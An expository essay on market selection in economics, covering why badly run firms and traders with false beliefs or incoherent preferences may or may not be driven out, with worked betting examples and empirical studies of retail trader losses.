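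Markets can take a very long time to drive out badly run firms. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 6% a year and the other by 5%, the faster one is only about 1.6 times as large after 50 years. An owner who has already paid for a factory will also keep it open as long as sales cover its running costs, even if he would not build it again.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, describes simulations in which competition between organizations took a very long time to approach a stable outcome. In many of them, stronger strategies never replaced weaker ones that had become established early. It also describes a model in which luck has lasting effects and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results in that model come increasingly from luck, and selection can favour less skilled firms.

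Some poor management persists. In 2007 the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen reported that American and European manufacturing had a long tail of very badly managed firms, which were more common where competition was weak.

#### Supermarkets that charge the same price everywhere

Some of the best evidence of a long-lasting mistake comes from American shops. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) used checkout records from 2006 to 2014, including those from 9,415 food stores in 64 chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although some stores served much richer customers or had many more competitors nearby.

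A chain can usually earn more by charging different prices in different stores. If raising a product's price by 1% loses a store *e*% of its sales of that product, the most profitable price in the model is *e*/(*e* − 1) times what another unit costs the store. In a typical chain, *e* was about 2.2 in the stores where customers were least sensitive to price and 2.8 where they were most sensitive. The most profitable prices are then 1.82 and 1.55 times the cost, so the first group of stores should have charged 17% more than the second, but it charged only 0.4% more.

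DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could have made another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store. The chains did better at setting their overall price level, as those with richer customers charged more on average, by roughly the most profitable amount in the model.

A chain may be sensible not to vary its prices if varying them costs too much. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues) found that at five large supermarket chains, changing prices cost an average of $105,887 a year per store, or 0.70% of revenue. That is less than half of the profit that DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate the median chain gave up. It was also 35.2% of the stores' net margins, which implies that they kept about 2% of revenue as profit. If the median chain had similar margins, better prices would have raised its profit by about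 80%.

Customers might also resent a chain that charged more in some neighbourhoods, so uniform prices could be profitable. People in the industry mentioned this concern, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that managers' inertia matters more. When 114 stores moved from one chain to another, their prices quickly switched to the new owner's, so prices seem to have depended more on company policy than on local conditions.

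The mistake could last because most chains made it. As Alchian argued, a firm's survival depends on how well it does relative to its rivals, and a chain that gives up 1.6% of its revenue is in no danger from rivals that give up as much.

Firms may also take more care when they have more at stake. In 2008 Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared electricity companies' bids in a Texas market with the most profitable bids they could have made. Companies with large amounts to sell came close to those bids, while many small ones were far off.

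### Is consistency what survives?

These studies measured output, prices, costs and closures, but not whether firms' choices satisfied the expected-utility axioms. A firm that makes the same pricing mistake in every store may still satisfy them. Bad management may come from false beliefs about costs or customers, or from managers who put their own comfort ahead of the owners' profits, neither of which violates the axioms.

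Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer is coherent and still fails. The cautious owner may be coherent too, since, as Dutta and Radner point out, someone who cares only about keeping the firm alive also has a utility function. Their model therefore selects between two goals that a coherent owner could have. A firm would survive just as well if its owner took out $1 million a year from habit, even if her other preferences were circular, as long as they never cost the firm money.

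Inconsistency matters to a firm's survival when it raises costs or reduces sales. A company that keeps paying to reverse its decisions, perhaps because its board keeps returning to plans it had voted to drop, has higher costs than a rival that sticks to its plans. It may still survive if it has a better location, a more popular product or a more patient owner. The pressure on such a firm is greatest where customers can switch easily and rivals don't waste money in the same way.

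## Which traders does the theory of market selection say will survive?

A badly run firm can last as long as mistaken investors have money to put into it, so its survival depends partly on theirs. Traders are also easier to model than firms, because only what they save and buy affects how they do. In the standard model, described in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008), traders live forever and bet with each other repeatedly on uncertain events. They all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but they can differ in wealth, beliefs, patience and attitude to risk.

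### How betting moves wealth

Suppose each day has a 60% chance of rain, whatever the weather was before. This time Ann's beliefs are consistent. She correctly gives rain a 60% chance every day, and Bob gives it 50%. Each day they can buy the same kinds of rain and dry tickets as before on the next day's weather. Their satisfaction, like that of Laibson's three-day consumer, is the natural logarithm of what they consume.

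Such traders spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each day and divide the rest between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs. If Ann stakes a fraction x of her investment on rain, her expected satisfaction increases with 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), which is highest when x is 0.6.

Say each of them invests $100. Ann puts $60 on rain and $40 on dry weather, while Bob puts $50 on each. A rain ticket and a dry ticket together always pay one dollar, so their $200 buys 200 of each. They have staked $110 on rain and $90 on dry weather, so a rain ticket costs 55 cents and a dry ticket costs 45 cents.

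The price of 55 cents is halfway between Ann's and Bob's beliefs because they are equally rich. In general, the price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Ann had three times as much money as Bob, a rain ticket would cost 57.5 cents.

If it rains, Ann collects $109.09 and Bob $90.91, which is five sixths as much. If it stays dry, Ann collects $88.89 and Bob $111.11, which is five quarters as much. Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the comparison. After T days, n of them rainy, the ratio of Bob's wealth to Ann's is

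(0.5/0.6)ⁿ × (0.5/0.4)ᵀ⁻ⁿ

times what it was at the start.

In a typical ten days, six are rainy and Bob's wealth relative to Ann's falls by 18%. At that pace the ratio halves about every 34 days. After a hundred days Bob has about 13% as much as Ann, and after a thousand he has about two billionths as much. The price of a rain ticket climbs towards 60 cents as his influence on it shrinks.

Blume and Easley point out that shares of wealth in this market change the way a good statistician's probabilities do. A statistician who at first considered a 60% and a 50% chance of rain equally plausible would give the 60% theory a probability of 54.5% after one rainy day. Ann's share of the wealth after one rainy day is also 54.5%, and the two numbers stay equal from then on.

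### Accuracy and patience

To measure how far a belief is from the truth, Blume and Easley use a quantity called relative entropy. If the true chance of rain is q and a trader believes it is b, the distance is

q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)).

It is zero for Ann and 0.0201 for Bob. The logarithm of Bob's wealth also falls behind Ann's by an average of 0.0201 a day.

Patience also matters. A trader's discount factor is the fraction by which she multiplies satisfaction for each day she has to wait for it, and a trader with logarithmic utility invests that fraction of her wealth. A trader's survival index is the logarithm of her discount factor minus the distance of her beliefs from the truth. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98.

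| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of discount factor | −0.0513 | −0.0202 |
| Distance of beliefs from the truth | 0 | 0.0201 |
| Survival index | −0.0513 | −0.0403 |

Bob now has the higher index. He still loses on his bets, but he saves 98% of his wealth each day while Ann saves 95%, so the ratio of her wealth to his falls by half about every 63 days. The price of a rain ticket falls towards 50 cents and stays wrong. Bob would drive Ann out with any discount factor above about 0.97.

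A trader vanishes if her consumption falls to zero in the long run, and survives otherwise. Blume and Easley prove that every trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Their proof assumes a complete market, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event, and a limit on the total amount there is to consume. It doesn't require logarithmic utility.

In such a market, people trade until nobody can gain by moving consumption from one possible future to another. If Ann and Bob are equally patient, each day whose weather Ann forecasts better than Bob raises the value to Bob of another unit of food relative to its value to Ann. In the long run this ratio grows without limit. Ann can never eat more than the economy produces, so the value of another unit to her cannot fall toward zero. Its value to Bob must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as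 his consumption falls to zero. The theorem does not cover the gambler who staked everything on a favourable coin, because an extra dollar was worth the same to him however poor he was.

Blume and Easley (1992) showed that if everyone saves at the same rate, traders who bet as Ann does end up with all the wealth. But if nobody bets that way, the most accurate traders don't necessarily win. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended this result to every economy in which no one can gain without someone else losing.

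Sandroni's standard of accuracy is strict. Beker's (2016) lecture slides, *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, give the example of a coin that always lands heads and a trader who, on day t, thinks the chance of heads is 1 − 1/t. His forecasts improve every day, and by day 100 he is 99% sure of heads. But if he started betting on day two against someone who knew the truth, by day 100 he would have only a hundredth of her wealth (½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on up to 99/100), and he eventually vanishes.

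Slow learners can vanish too. If two equally patient traders are both learning how the world works, the one with more unknown quantities to estimate falls further and further behind, even though both eventually learn the truth. Results about learners need some care, because Massari (2013), in *Comment on If you're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to a theorem in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper about when a trader with a given way of learning would vanish.

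Sometimes no trader takes over the market for good. Suppose a coin is fair, one trader believes that heads has a 60% chance, another believes 40%, and they are equally patient. Their beliefs are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5, so each trader has almost all the wealth at some times and almost none at others. The price of a ticket on heads therefore keeps moving between nearly 60 cents and nearly 40.

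### Everyone in the model is already coherent

These results are about the accuracy and patience of traders who are all assumed to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The model therefore excludes the woman in the opening example who gave rain and no rain a 60% chance each.

Blume and Easley prove that the axioms don't force traders to learn sensibly. Suppose a man says on Sunday that there is a 70% chance of rain on Monday. If it rains, he will put the chance of rain on Tuesday at 20%, because he thinks the clouds will be empty. If it stays dry, he will put it at 90%. Multiplying gives a 14% chance of rain on both days, 56% of rain and then a dry day, 27% of a dry day and then rain, and 3% of two dry days. These add up to 100%, so his forecasts are a coherent belief about the two days.

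The same multiplication works for any number of days and any rule for changing one's mind. If each day's forecast obeys the rules of probability, the whole sequence fits some coherent belief about the future, however unreasonable the forecasts are. An observer who knew only a trader's daily forecasts could therefore never show that she was breaking the axioms.

So a coherent trader can have any forecasts, and the survival index separates good forecasts from bad. Finding out whether traders who break the axioms would vanish requires a model that includes such traders.

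### How a mistaken trader can win

If the market is incomplete, traders may be unable to bet on what they disagree about. In Blume and Easley's example, two equally patient traders save through an asset that doubles their money each period. One of them knows this and the other thinks it triples their money. With their utility function, traders save more when they expect a higher return, so the one who is right invests a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist invests three eighths.

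Both actually earn the same return, but the share of his wealth that he saves is one and a half times hers. If they start out equally rich, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. She would bet him that the asset will only double, but the market has no tickets for that bet. In a similar example with less extreme beliefs, adding the missing tickets makes the optimist's share of wealth shrink toward zero.

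Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but others have found the same problem in different settings. *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) shows that traders with a range of beliefs, including some wrong ones, can survive in incomplete markets however patient they are. But according to Blume and Easley, Sandroni showed that among traders with logarithmic utility, those with correct beliefs have an advantage even when the market is incomplete.

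#### Growing economies

The theorem can also fail if the economy grows without limit, because survival then also depends on how quickly a trader's satisfaction levels off as she consumes more. If it levels off quickly, she has less reason to save for a future in which she will be rich anyway. For a common family of utility functions, Blume and Easley derive a new index by adding (1 − γ) × g to the old one, where g is the economy's growth rate and γ measures how quickly satisfaction levels off. γ is 1 for a logarithmic trader and higher for one whose satisfaction levels off faster.

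Suppose Ann and Bob are equally patient again, but the economy grows by 3% a period and Ann has a γ of 2, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Growth lowers Ann's index by 0.03 and does not change Bob's. His wrong beliefs lower his index by only 0.0201, so he drives her out. Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk.

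*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) similarly finds that even a slight difference in preferences can let an investor dominate with beliefs that are persistently and substantially wrong. When preferences are identical, the mistaken investor vanishes, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". In the rain example, if Bob believed that the chance of rain was 58% instead of 50%, his wealth relative to Ann's would halve only about every 840 days.

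Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, remove saving from the problem. Their two traders own a stock that pays a single dividend at a distant date and consume nothing until then. One knows the expected dividend's average growth rate, and the other misjudges it. If both have logarithmic utility, the trader who misjudges it vanishes. If both are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, a trader who moderately overestimates growth survives and the one with correct beliefs vanishes.

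In one of their illustrations, average growth is 12% a period, and a trader who expects 25% drives out a trader whose beliefs are correct. A pessimist would not survive, nor would anyone who expected more than about 38%. The trader with correct beliefs is cautious and wants protection against bad times, which the optimist's bets make cheap. She gives up wealth in good times to have more in bad ones, and since good times are more likely, the optimist usually ends up richer.

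Kogan and colleagues also show that a trader can lose nearly all her money and still move prices. In their simplest example, a trader with almost no wealth halves the price of a stock by buying most of what there will be to consume in the very worst outcomes. Those outcomes are unlikely, but everyone else badly wants something to live on if they happen, so a small purchase has a large effect.

#### Very large markets

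With enough traders, somebody will be right by luck. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines an urn with one red ball and one white ball. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can look into the urn before each draw, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief, such as that 37% of draws will be red. Between them, the unskilled traders hold every possible belief of this kind.

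All the unskilled traders are wrong, because they assume fixed odds and the odds change every day. But the share of red draws eventually settles down, and some of these traders will happen to have believed in a share close to it. As a group, the unskilled traders also do as well as the skilled ones, because their probabilities average out to the true probability. For example, the true chance that the first two draws are both red is ½ × ⅔, or one third. An unskilled trader who thinks that a fraction i of draws are red puts this chance at i², and the average of i² over all fractions from 0 to 1 is also one third.

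The two groups' forecasts are equally good on the whole, so which group survives depends on how much each saves. Each unskilled trader thinks tickets on his favourite future are a bargain. If γ is below 1, people save more when they see a bargain, so the unskilled group saves more than the skilled one. The skilled traders then eventually vanish, and the lucky unskilled traders hold the wealth. Prices still become accurate, so accurate prices don't prove that skilled traders have survived.

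### The dispute over noise traders

A noise trader trades on worthless information as if it were useful. In the 1960s, economists such as Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued that better-informed investors would limit noise traders' influence on prices or take their money. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues challenged this view in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989). They argued that noise traders change their minds unpredictably, which makes prices risky and deters informed investors from betting heavily against them. Noise traders bear much of the risk they create, and can earn higher average returns than informed investors as a reward for bearing it.

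Blume and Easley reply that a high average return does not make a trader likely to survive. The gambler with the favourable coin had an excellent average return and almost certainly went broke. That model also fixes the number of noise traders from the start, so it can't show whether they would die out.

The same four economists addressed survival directly in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991). Their noise traders underestimate risk and so take too much of it. Each one's share of the wealth almost certainly shrinks in the end, but the economists argued that a lucky few would grow rich quickly enough for the group to dominate. One objection is that the noise traders in this model have no effect on prices, so they aren't really trading with the informed investors. If they came to own most of the market, their mistakes would move prices,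 and the informed investors could profit.

Blume and Easley's main objection is mathematical. In a simplified version of their example, each trader bets on her own coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. Money staked on the right side doubles, and all traders reinvest all their money. Informed traders put 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails. Noise traders think heads has a 90% chance and put 90% on it.

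On average, a noise trader's wealth grows by 16% a toss and an informed trader's by 4%. But a noise trader whose coin lands heads six times in ten loses about 25% a toss, while an informed trader with the same results gains 2%. The noise traders' high average comes from a few traders whose coins land heads almost every time.

If there are infinitely many noise traders, the group ends up with nearly all the wealth, because there are always enough lucky ones, however long trading continues. With any finite number, their luck eventually runs out and the group ends up with nearly nothing. De Long and colleagues in effect let the number of traders go to infinity before time does. Blume and Easley think this is the wrong order, because no real economy has infinitely many traders.

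They are right about the very long run, but that can be a long way off. With a million traders of each kind, the noise traders in the coin example would own about 90% of the wealth after 20 tosses. By 300 tosses they would almost certainly own next to nothing. If each toss stands for a year's investment, only the 20-toss figure falls within an investor's lifetime. Blume and Easley think the simplest case for noise traders' survival is instead that informed traders may lack a way to bet against them.

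*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) argues that disciplined and careless traders can coexist. In its model, disciplined traders profit from careless traders' mistakes, and careless traders benefit because disciplined ones make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to true values. Whichever kind does better increases its share of the market. In the main example, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders, whatever the starting mix. Making disciplined trading cheaper, for instance by using computers, raises that share, but careless traders disappear only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than careless trading by a wide enough margin.

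This is weaker evidence than a model of actual trades, because Zhang assumes the benefits that each kind gives the other, and the model has no prices or bets from which to derive them. Blume and Easley had already criticised, in 2008, models in which behaviour spreads by a formula taken from game theory, with no explanation of how people in a market would come to follow it.

### Traders who learn from experience

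Many traders are now computer programs that adjust their bets as results come in. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare two ways of doing this. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each theory on a list and updates these probabilities by the rules of probability. A no-regret learner adjusts its bets without any theories about the world, so as to do nearly as well as it would have done with whichever fixed division of its money turned out best.

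A trader's regret is how far it falls short of that ideal, measured in the logarithm of wealth. If it rained on 62 of 100 days, the ideal was to put 62% on rain every day. Since all the traders face the same ideal, the difference between two traders' regrets, together with their starting wealth, gives the exact ratio of their wealth. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount.

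The best no-regret methods have regret that grows only with the logarithm of time, which computer scientists consider very good. Easley and colleagues prove that the share of wealth held by a trader using such a method still shrinks toward zero against a Bayesian who has a short list of theories that includes the truth. The Bayesian soon settles on the right theory, and its expected regret stops growing.

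A Bayesian whose list leaves out the true theory does much worse. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and the Bayesian considers only 50% and 70%. By the measure of distance above, 50% is slightly closer to the truth, so the Bayesian becomes ever more certain of 50% and loses money at the same rate as Bob. The no-regret learner converges on 60% and drives the Bayesian out of the market. It also drives out a Bayesian that has the true theory on its list but makes tiny random errors when it updates.

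Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. A Bayesian can keep a little weight on every theory, so that it recovers quickly if the world changes, or it can run a no-regret method alongside and switch to it after falling too far behind. Both make the trader less confident in its own theories.

All of these models assume that the true chance of rain doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer dropped that assumption in a comment called *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026). In their model, the chance of an event is the average of everyone's beliefs about it. People put some weight on the latest event when they update their beliefs, and newcomers with random beliefs replace those who die.

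In this market, the price of a bet on an event depends on the average of people's beliefs weighted by wealth, but the event's true chance is the unweighted average. Suppose 99 people think an event has a 40% chance and one person, who owns half of all the wealth, thinks it has a 90% chance. The true chance is then 40.5%, but a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 65 cents. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), people in this model keep disagreeing, so they keep trading. Some become extremely rich for a time through bold bets that succeed, which pulls the price further from the true chance. Accurate beliefs give no lasting advantage here, because the true chance changes whenever people change their minds.

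## Do traders who break the expected-utility axioms die out in these models?

Economists have added traders who break the axioms to these models in two ways. Some replace expected utility with another theory of preference, under which each trader still ranks all the options and takes the best. Others leave preferences out and specify how much each trader saves and how he divides his money between assets.

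### Traders who dislike unknown odds

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Some people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour pays. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. If such a person has probabilities in mind, they must think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. No consistent set of probabilities allows that, so the pattern breaks the independence axiom.

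*Living with ambiguity* (Condie, 2008) models ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a range of probabilities and judge every bet by the worst one in the range. They trade in a complete market with expected-utility traders who know the true probabilities. Their survival depends on whether the economy as a whole faces risk, meaning that the total amount available to consume varies.

Suppose every trader has the same amount of food in wet weather as in dry. The true chance of rain is 60%. Ann knows this, while Emma thinks the chance could be anything from 50% to 70%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents. If Emma buys one, the worst case is a 50% chance of rain, which makes the ticket worth only 50 cents. If she sells one, the worst case is a 70% chance, which means she gets 60 cents for a ticket worth 70. So she does neither. Ann has nothing to gain from trading at 60 cents either,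 so each eats her own food and both survive. Emma has no effect on the price.

Emma's incoherence protects her here. If she had settled on a coherent belief of 50%, she would have sold rain tickets to Ann and gradually lost her wealth, as Bob did.

Suppose the economy produces 300 units of food on a wet day and 100 on a dry one. Somebody has to bear that risk. If Emma bears part of it, she has more to eat when it rains, so her worst case is the lowest chance of rain, 50%. She then behaves exactly like Bob and, if she is no more patient than Ann, vanishes as he did.

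If Emma's range is very wide, say from 10% to 90%, she may insist on having the same amount whether or not it rains. Ann then bears all the risk and earns a premium for it, because rain tickets are cheap. Her wealth grows faster than Emma's, and Emma again vanishes. Blume and Easley conclude from Condie's work that ambiguity-averse traders of this kind either vanish or survive without affecting prices in the long run.

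Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, point out two weaknesses in this test. Emma's rival knows the true probability and Emma doesn't, so her losses may come from her ignorance rather than her dislike of unknown odds. Always assuming the worst is also an extreme form of that dislike.

In their own model, all traders have the same correct information. For example, everyone might know that the chance of rain is 40% on half of days and 80% on the other half, but never know which kind of day it is. An expected-utility trader treats this as a 60% chance every day. An ambiguity-averse trader wants to insure against uncertainty about the odds, but the market sells tickets only on the weather.

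As in Condie's model, this trader acts like an expected-utility trader with wrong beliefs, which reduces her chance of surviving. But she may also save more than the others, which increases it. The net effect depends on how her dislike of unknown odds changes with her wealth. If it becomes much stronger as she gets poorer, she saves more and more as she approaches ruin. Guerdjikova and Sciubba find that she then has a positive chance of surviving, and when she does, she has a lasting effect on prices. If her dislike doesn't change with wealth, she gets no such boost to her savings, and on average she vanishes whenever the economy faces risk. If the odds never change, everyone eventually learns them, and she survives as an ordinary expected-utility trader would.

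### Rules instead of preferences

The mathematician John Kelly worked out in 1956 how to bet so that one's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, gives the example of a gambler who can make 50 even-money bets, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. If he stakes everything each time, he will almost certainly go broke. If he stakes a third of his money each time, he will typically end up with about 17 times his starting money.

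At even money, betting a third of one's money and keeping the rest has the same result as betting two thirds on winning and one third on losing. The Kelly rule is therefore to divide one's money in proportion to the true probabilities, as Ann does with her rain and dry tickets.

Blume and Easley's 1992 result about traders who bet as Ann does is part of a more general one. Wealth moves towards the traders whose rule makes their share of it grow fastest, whatever their reasons for following that rule. The Kelly rule does this for a trader who saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else. Someone with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would choose the Kelly rule, but someone else might copy it from a friend.

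The rule is also the best one in markets with more complicated assets, according to later research that Blume and Easley describe. A trader who follows it there divides his money in proportion to each asset's expected share of total payoffs.

#### An incoherent trader who beats a coherent one

Suppose Frank's bets depend on how someone describes them. He puts 65% of his money on rain if he hears about the chance of winning, and 55% if he hears about the chance of losing. The day and the prices are the same in both cases, so no fixed preference explains his choices. Bob, who is coherent but wrong, always puts half on rain, and he and Frank save equally.

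Bob's bets are 0.0201 from the truth, while Frank's are 0.0054 away on some days and 0.0051 on others by the same measure. If Frank hears each description equally often, Bob's wealth relative to Frank's halves about every 47 days, and after 1,000 days Frank will typically be about three million times richer than Bob. Frank's wealth relative to Ann's would halve about every 130 days and shrink toward zero, but only because his bets differ from 60%.

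Incoherent probabilities need not hurt a trader either. A woman who thinks rain has a 90% chance and dry weather a 60% chance, and who divides her money in proportion, puts 60% on rain and 40% on dry weather, just as Ann does. If she also saves as much as Ann, she keeps up with Ann forever. A lone dealer could sell her both tickets for $1.50, but in this market the two together always cost a dollar. The woman in the opening example, who gave rain and no rain a 60% chance each, would put half on each and lose money exactly as fast as Bob.

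#### When coherent traders with true beliefs fall behind

Coherence and true beliefs together don't guarantee the fastest growth in wealth. Suppose Gina's satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth, so she needs four times as much money to be twice as satisfied. She can bet at even money on a coin she knows lands heads 60% of the time. To maximize her expected utility, she should put 69% of her money on heads and the rest on tails. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, she has 1.1 times what she started with, while Frank, betting on the same coin in his erratic way, has about 4.4 times. She takes more risk than is best for growth because, to her, a small chance of great wealth makes up for it.

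This example depends on the odds staying at even money. If traders like Ann owned most of the wealth, a ticket on heads would cost about 60 cents, so Gina would see no bargain and would hold equal numbers of both tickets, as Ann would. That is why risk aversion does not affect the survival index in a complete market whose total wealth is limited.

Simulations also suggest that selection works less well when traders don't have logarithmic utility. LeBaron (2010) let wealth move between investors who forecast returns in different ways. When all the investors had logarithmic utility, wealth moved to those with the best methods. With other utility functions, wealth ended up with investors whose methods were far from the best.

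### Loss-averse traders

Easley and Yang (2015), in *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices*, study investors who care about gains and losses on their shares as well as about their consumption. These investors are loss-averse, as in prospect theory, and count a share as a loss if it earns less than a safe bond. They will vanish if loss aversion leaves their portfolio further than their rivals' from the one a logarithmic investor would choose. This usually happens because most investors in such models are already more cautious than a logarithmic investor, and loss-averse investors are more cautious still, so they miss out on the higher returns from shares.

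In an earlier version of the paper, Easley and Yang simulated an economy in which consumption grew by 6% or shrank by 2% each year with equal probability, roughly in line with US consumption growth in the 20th century. Loss-averse investors started with half the wealth. Those who minded losses 2.25 times as much as they enjoyed gains typically lost less than 30% of that share in 50 years and still had more than half of it after a century.

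Their effect on prices faded faster. In one case, loss-averse investors owned 90% of the wealth at first, and the premium that shares had to earn over bonds was about seven times what it would have been without them. After 50 years, it was typically about 3.4 times that level. Once these investors no longer dominated the market, they stopped holding shares, so other investors set the price.

Loss-averse investors vanish if they are only as patient as their rivals, but they can take over the market if they put about two percentage points more weight on the future.

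A limitation of Easley and Yang's test is that the rivals don't have standard preferences either. Economists usually use a single number, γ, to describe both a trader's attitude to risk and her willingness to move consumption from one year to another. The rivals have recursive preferences, which let the two vary separately. A person with such preferences may care about when she learns how a gamble turned out, even if she can't use the information. This is a mild departure from the standard theory, since her preferences are still complete and transitive.

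### Recursive preferences

Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, asks whether accurate traders still drive out inaccurate ones when everyone has recursive preferences. Two traders have the same preferences but different, fixed beliefs about how fast the economy grows. With standard preferences, the more accurate trader would always drive out the other.

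QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture that works through Borovička's results, includes an example in which one trader knows the true growth rate and the other overestimates it by half a percentage point. Both save more when they expect a higher return. The outcome depends on how much they dislike risk, on a scale where a logarithmic trader scores 1:

| Risk aversion of both traders | What happens in the long run |
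|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either trader may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

The optimist and the accurate trader can both survive because each saves more when she is nearly broke. When the optimist has almost no wealth, the accurate trader sets the prices, and shares look cheap to the optimist. She expects a high return, so she saves a lot and, in Borovička's phrase, can "outsave her extinction". When the accurate trader is nearly broke, the optimist sets the prices. The accurate trader thinks those prices are wrong and expects to profit from them, so she saves more too.

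The optimist also gains by holding more shares, which earn a premium for their risk. But her large bets make her wealth fluctuate, which slows its long-run growth. This matters less when both traders are cautious, because their bets are small. When both are bold, whoever has bad luck early makes wild bets that are likely to ruin her. That explains the first row of the table.

Standard preferences rule out a result like this because a single number sets both risk aversion and how saving responds to returns. A more risk-averse trader makes smaller bets but also saves less when she expects a high return, and these effects offset each other. QuantEcon shows that both traders can survive only if they are more risk-averse than standard preferences would imply from their willingness to shift consumption over time.

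*Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) adds a borrowing limit, which makes the market incomplete. Traders with mistaken expectations survive in that market too.

Both traders in Borovička's model have the same kind of preferences, so it is evidence about what happens to traders with false beliefs, not about how incoherent traders fare against coherent ones. If real people have recursive preferences, as many economists who study share prices assume, markets may be worse at eliminating traders with false beliefs than the standard model suggests.

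### Circular preferences

Beker, in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, observes that many traders who break the axioms behave like expected-utility traders with incorrect beliefs. This makes them easy to fit into the existing theory, but it also limits what the theory covers. Traders with ambiguity-averse, loss-averse or recursive preferences can all rank their options and choose the best one. None of the models cited here includes a trader with circular preferences, or one whose preferences reverse between choosing and pricing, as people's did in the money-pump experiments.

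Circular preferences are hard to include because prices in the usual models depend on what each trader most wants to buy. A trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no favourite among the three, so the model doesn't determine what she will buy. An economist could specify a rule for her choices, as in Blume and Easley's work on rules, but the result would depend on the rule.

Suppose she bets on rain exactly as Ann does, but her circular preferences cost her 1% of her wealth in needless trades every day. Her wealth relative to Ann's would halve every 69 days, eventually approaching zero. She would still do better than Bob, whose coherent but false belief costs him about twice as much. If competition between dealers cut the cost of her needless trades to zero, as in Laibson's three-day example, she would keep up with Ann however long she traded in circles.

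## Do losing traders leave real financial and betting markets?

In the standard models, a trader with false beliefs keeps trading and gets poorer until his bets no longer affect prices. Real traders can quit, learn from their losses, or use a salary to pay for more trading, and beginners can replace those who leave. The number of losing traders falls only if they quit or improve faster than new ones arrive.

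### Who loses, and to whom?

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) analyzed a complete record of trades on Taiwan's stock exchange. They calculated that trading lowered individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions gained 1.5 points a year. Virtually all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to go through at once instead of waiting for someone to accept them.

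Losses are much more common in India's market for futures and options. An option costs a small premium and pays out if a share or an index moves far enough by a set date. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study by two employees of the market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), uses records from 15 brokers who serve about 90% of the country's individual traders. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of the 7.86 million traders in the sample lost money. Their combined net loss was ₹917 billion, or roughly $10 billion.

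The average loss was about ₹117,000. Among traders whose income the regulator knew, nearly three quarters had declared less than ₹500,000 a year. This group lost about ₹103,000 on average, at least a fifth of a year's income.

Most of the money went to professionals. Firms trading on their own account made ₹445 billion before costs, and ten of them earned three quarters of it. Foreign investors made another ₹139 billion. In both groups, 99% of the profit went to firms that used trading algorithms.

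Prediction markets show a similar pattern. In 2025 the economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of the money they spent on them. As in Taiwan, traders who accepted other people's offers did worse than those who posted offers and waited.

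### Do losers quit?

Many losing traders leave quickly. In *Learning Fast or Slow*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018) used data from 1992 to 2006 to study Taiwan's day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day. More than 75% quit within two years, and unprofitable traders were more likely to quit.

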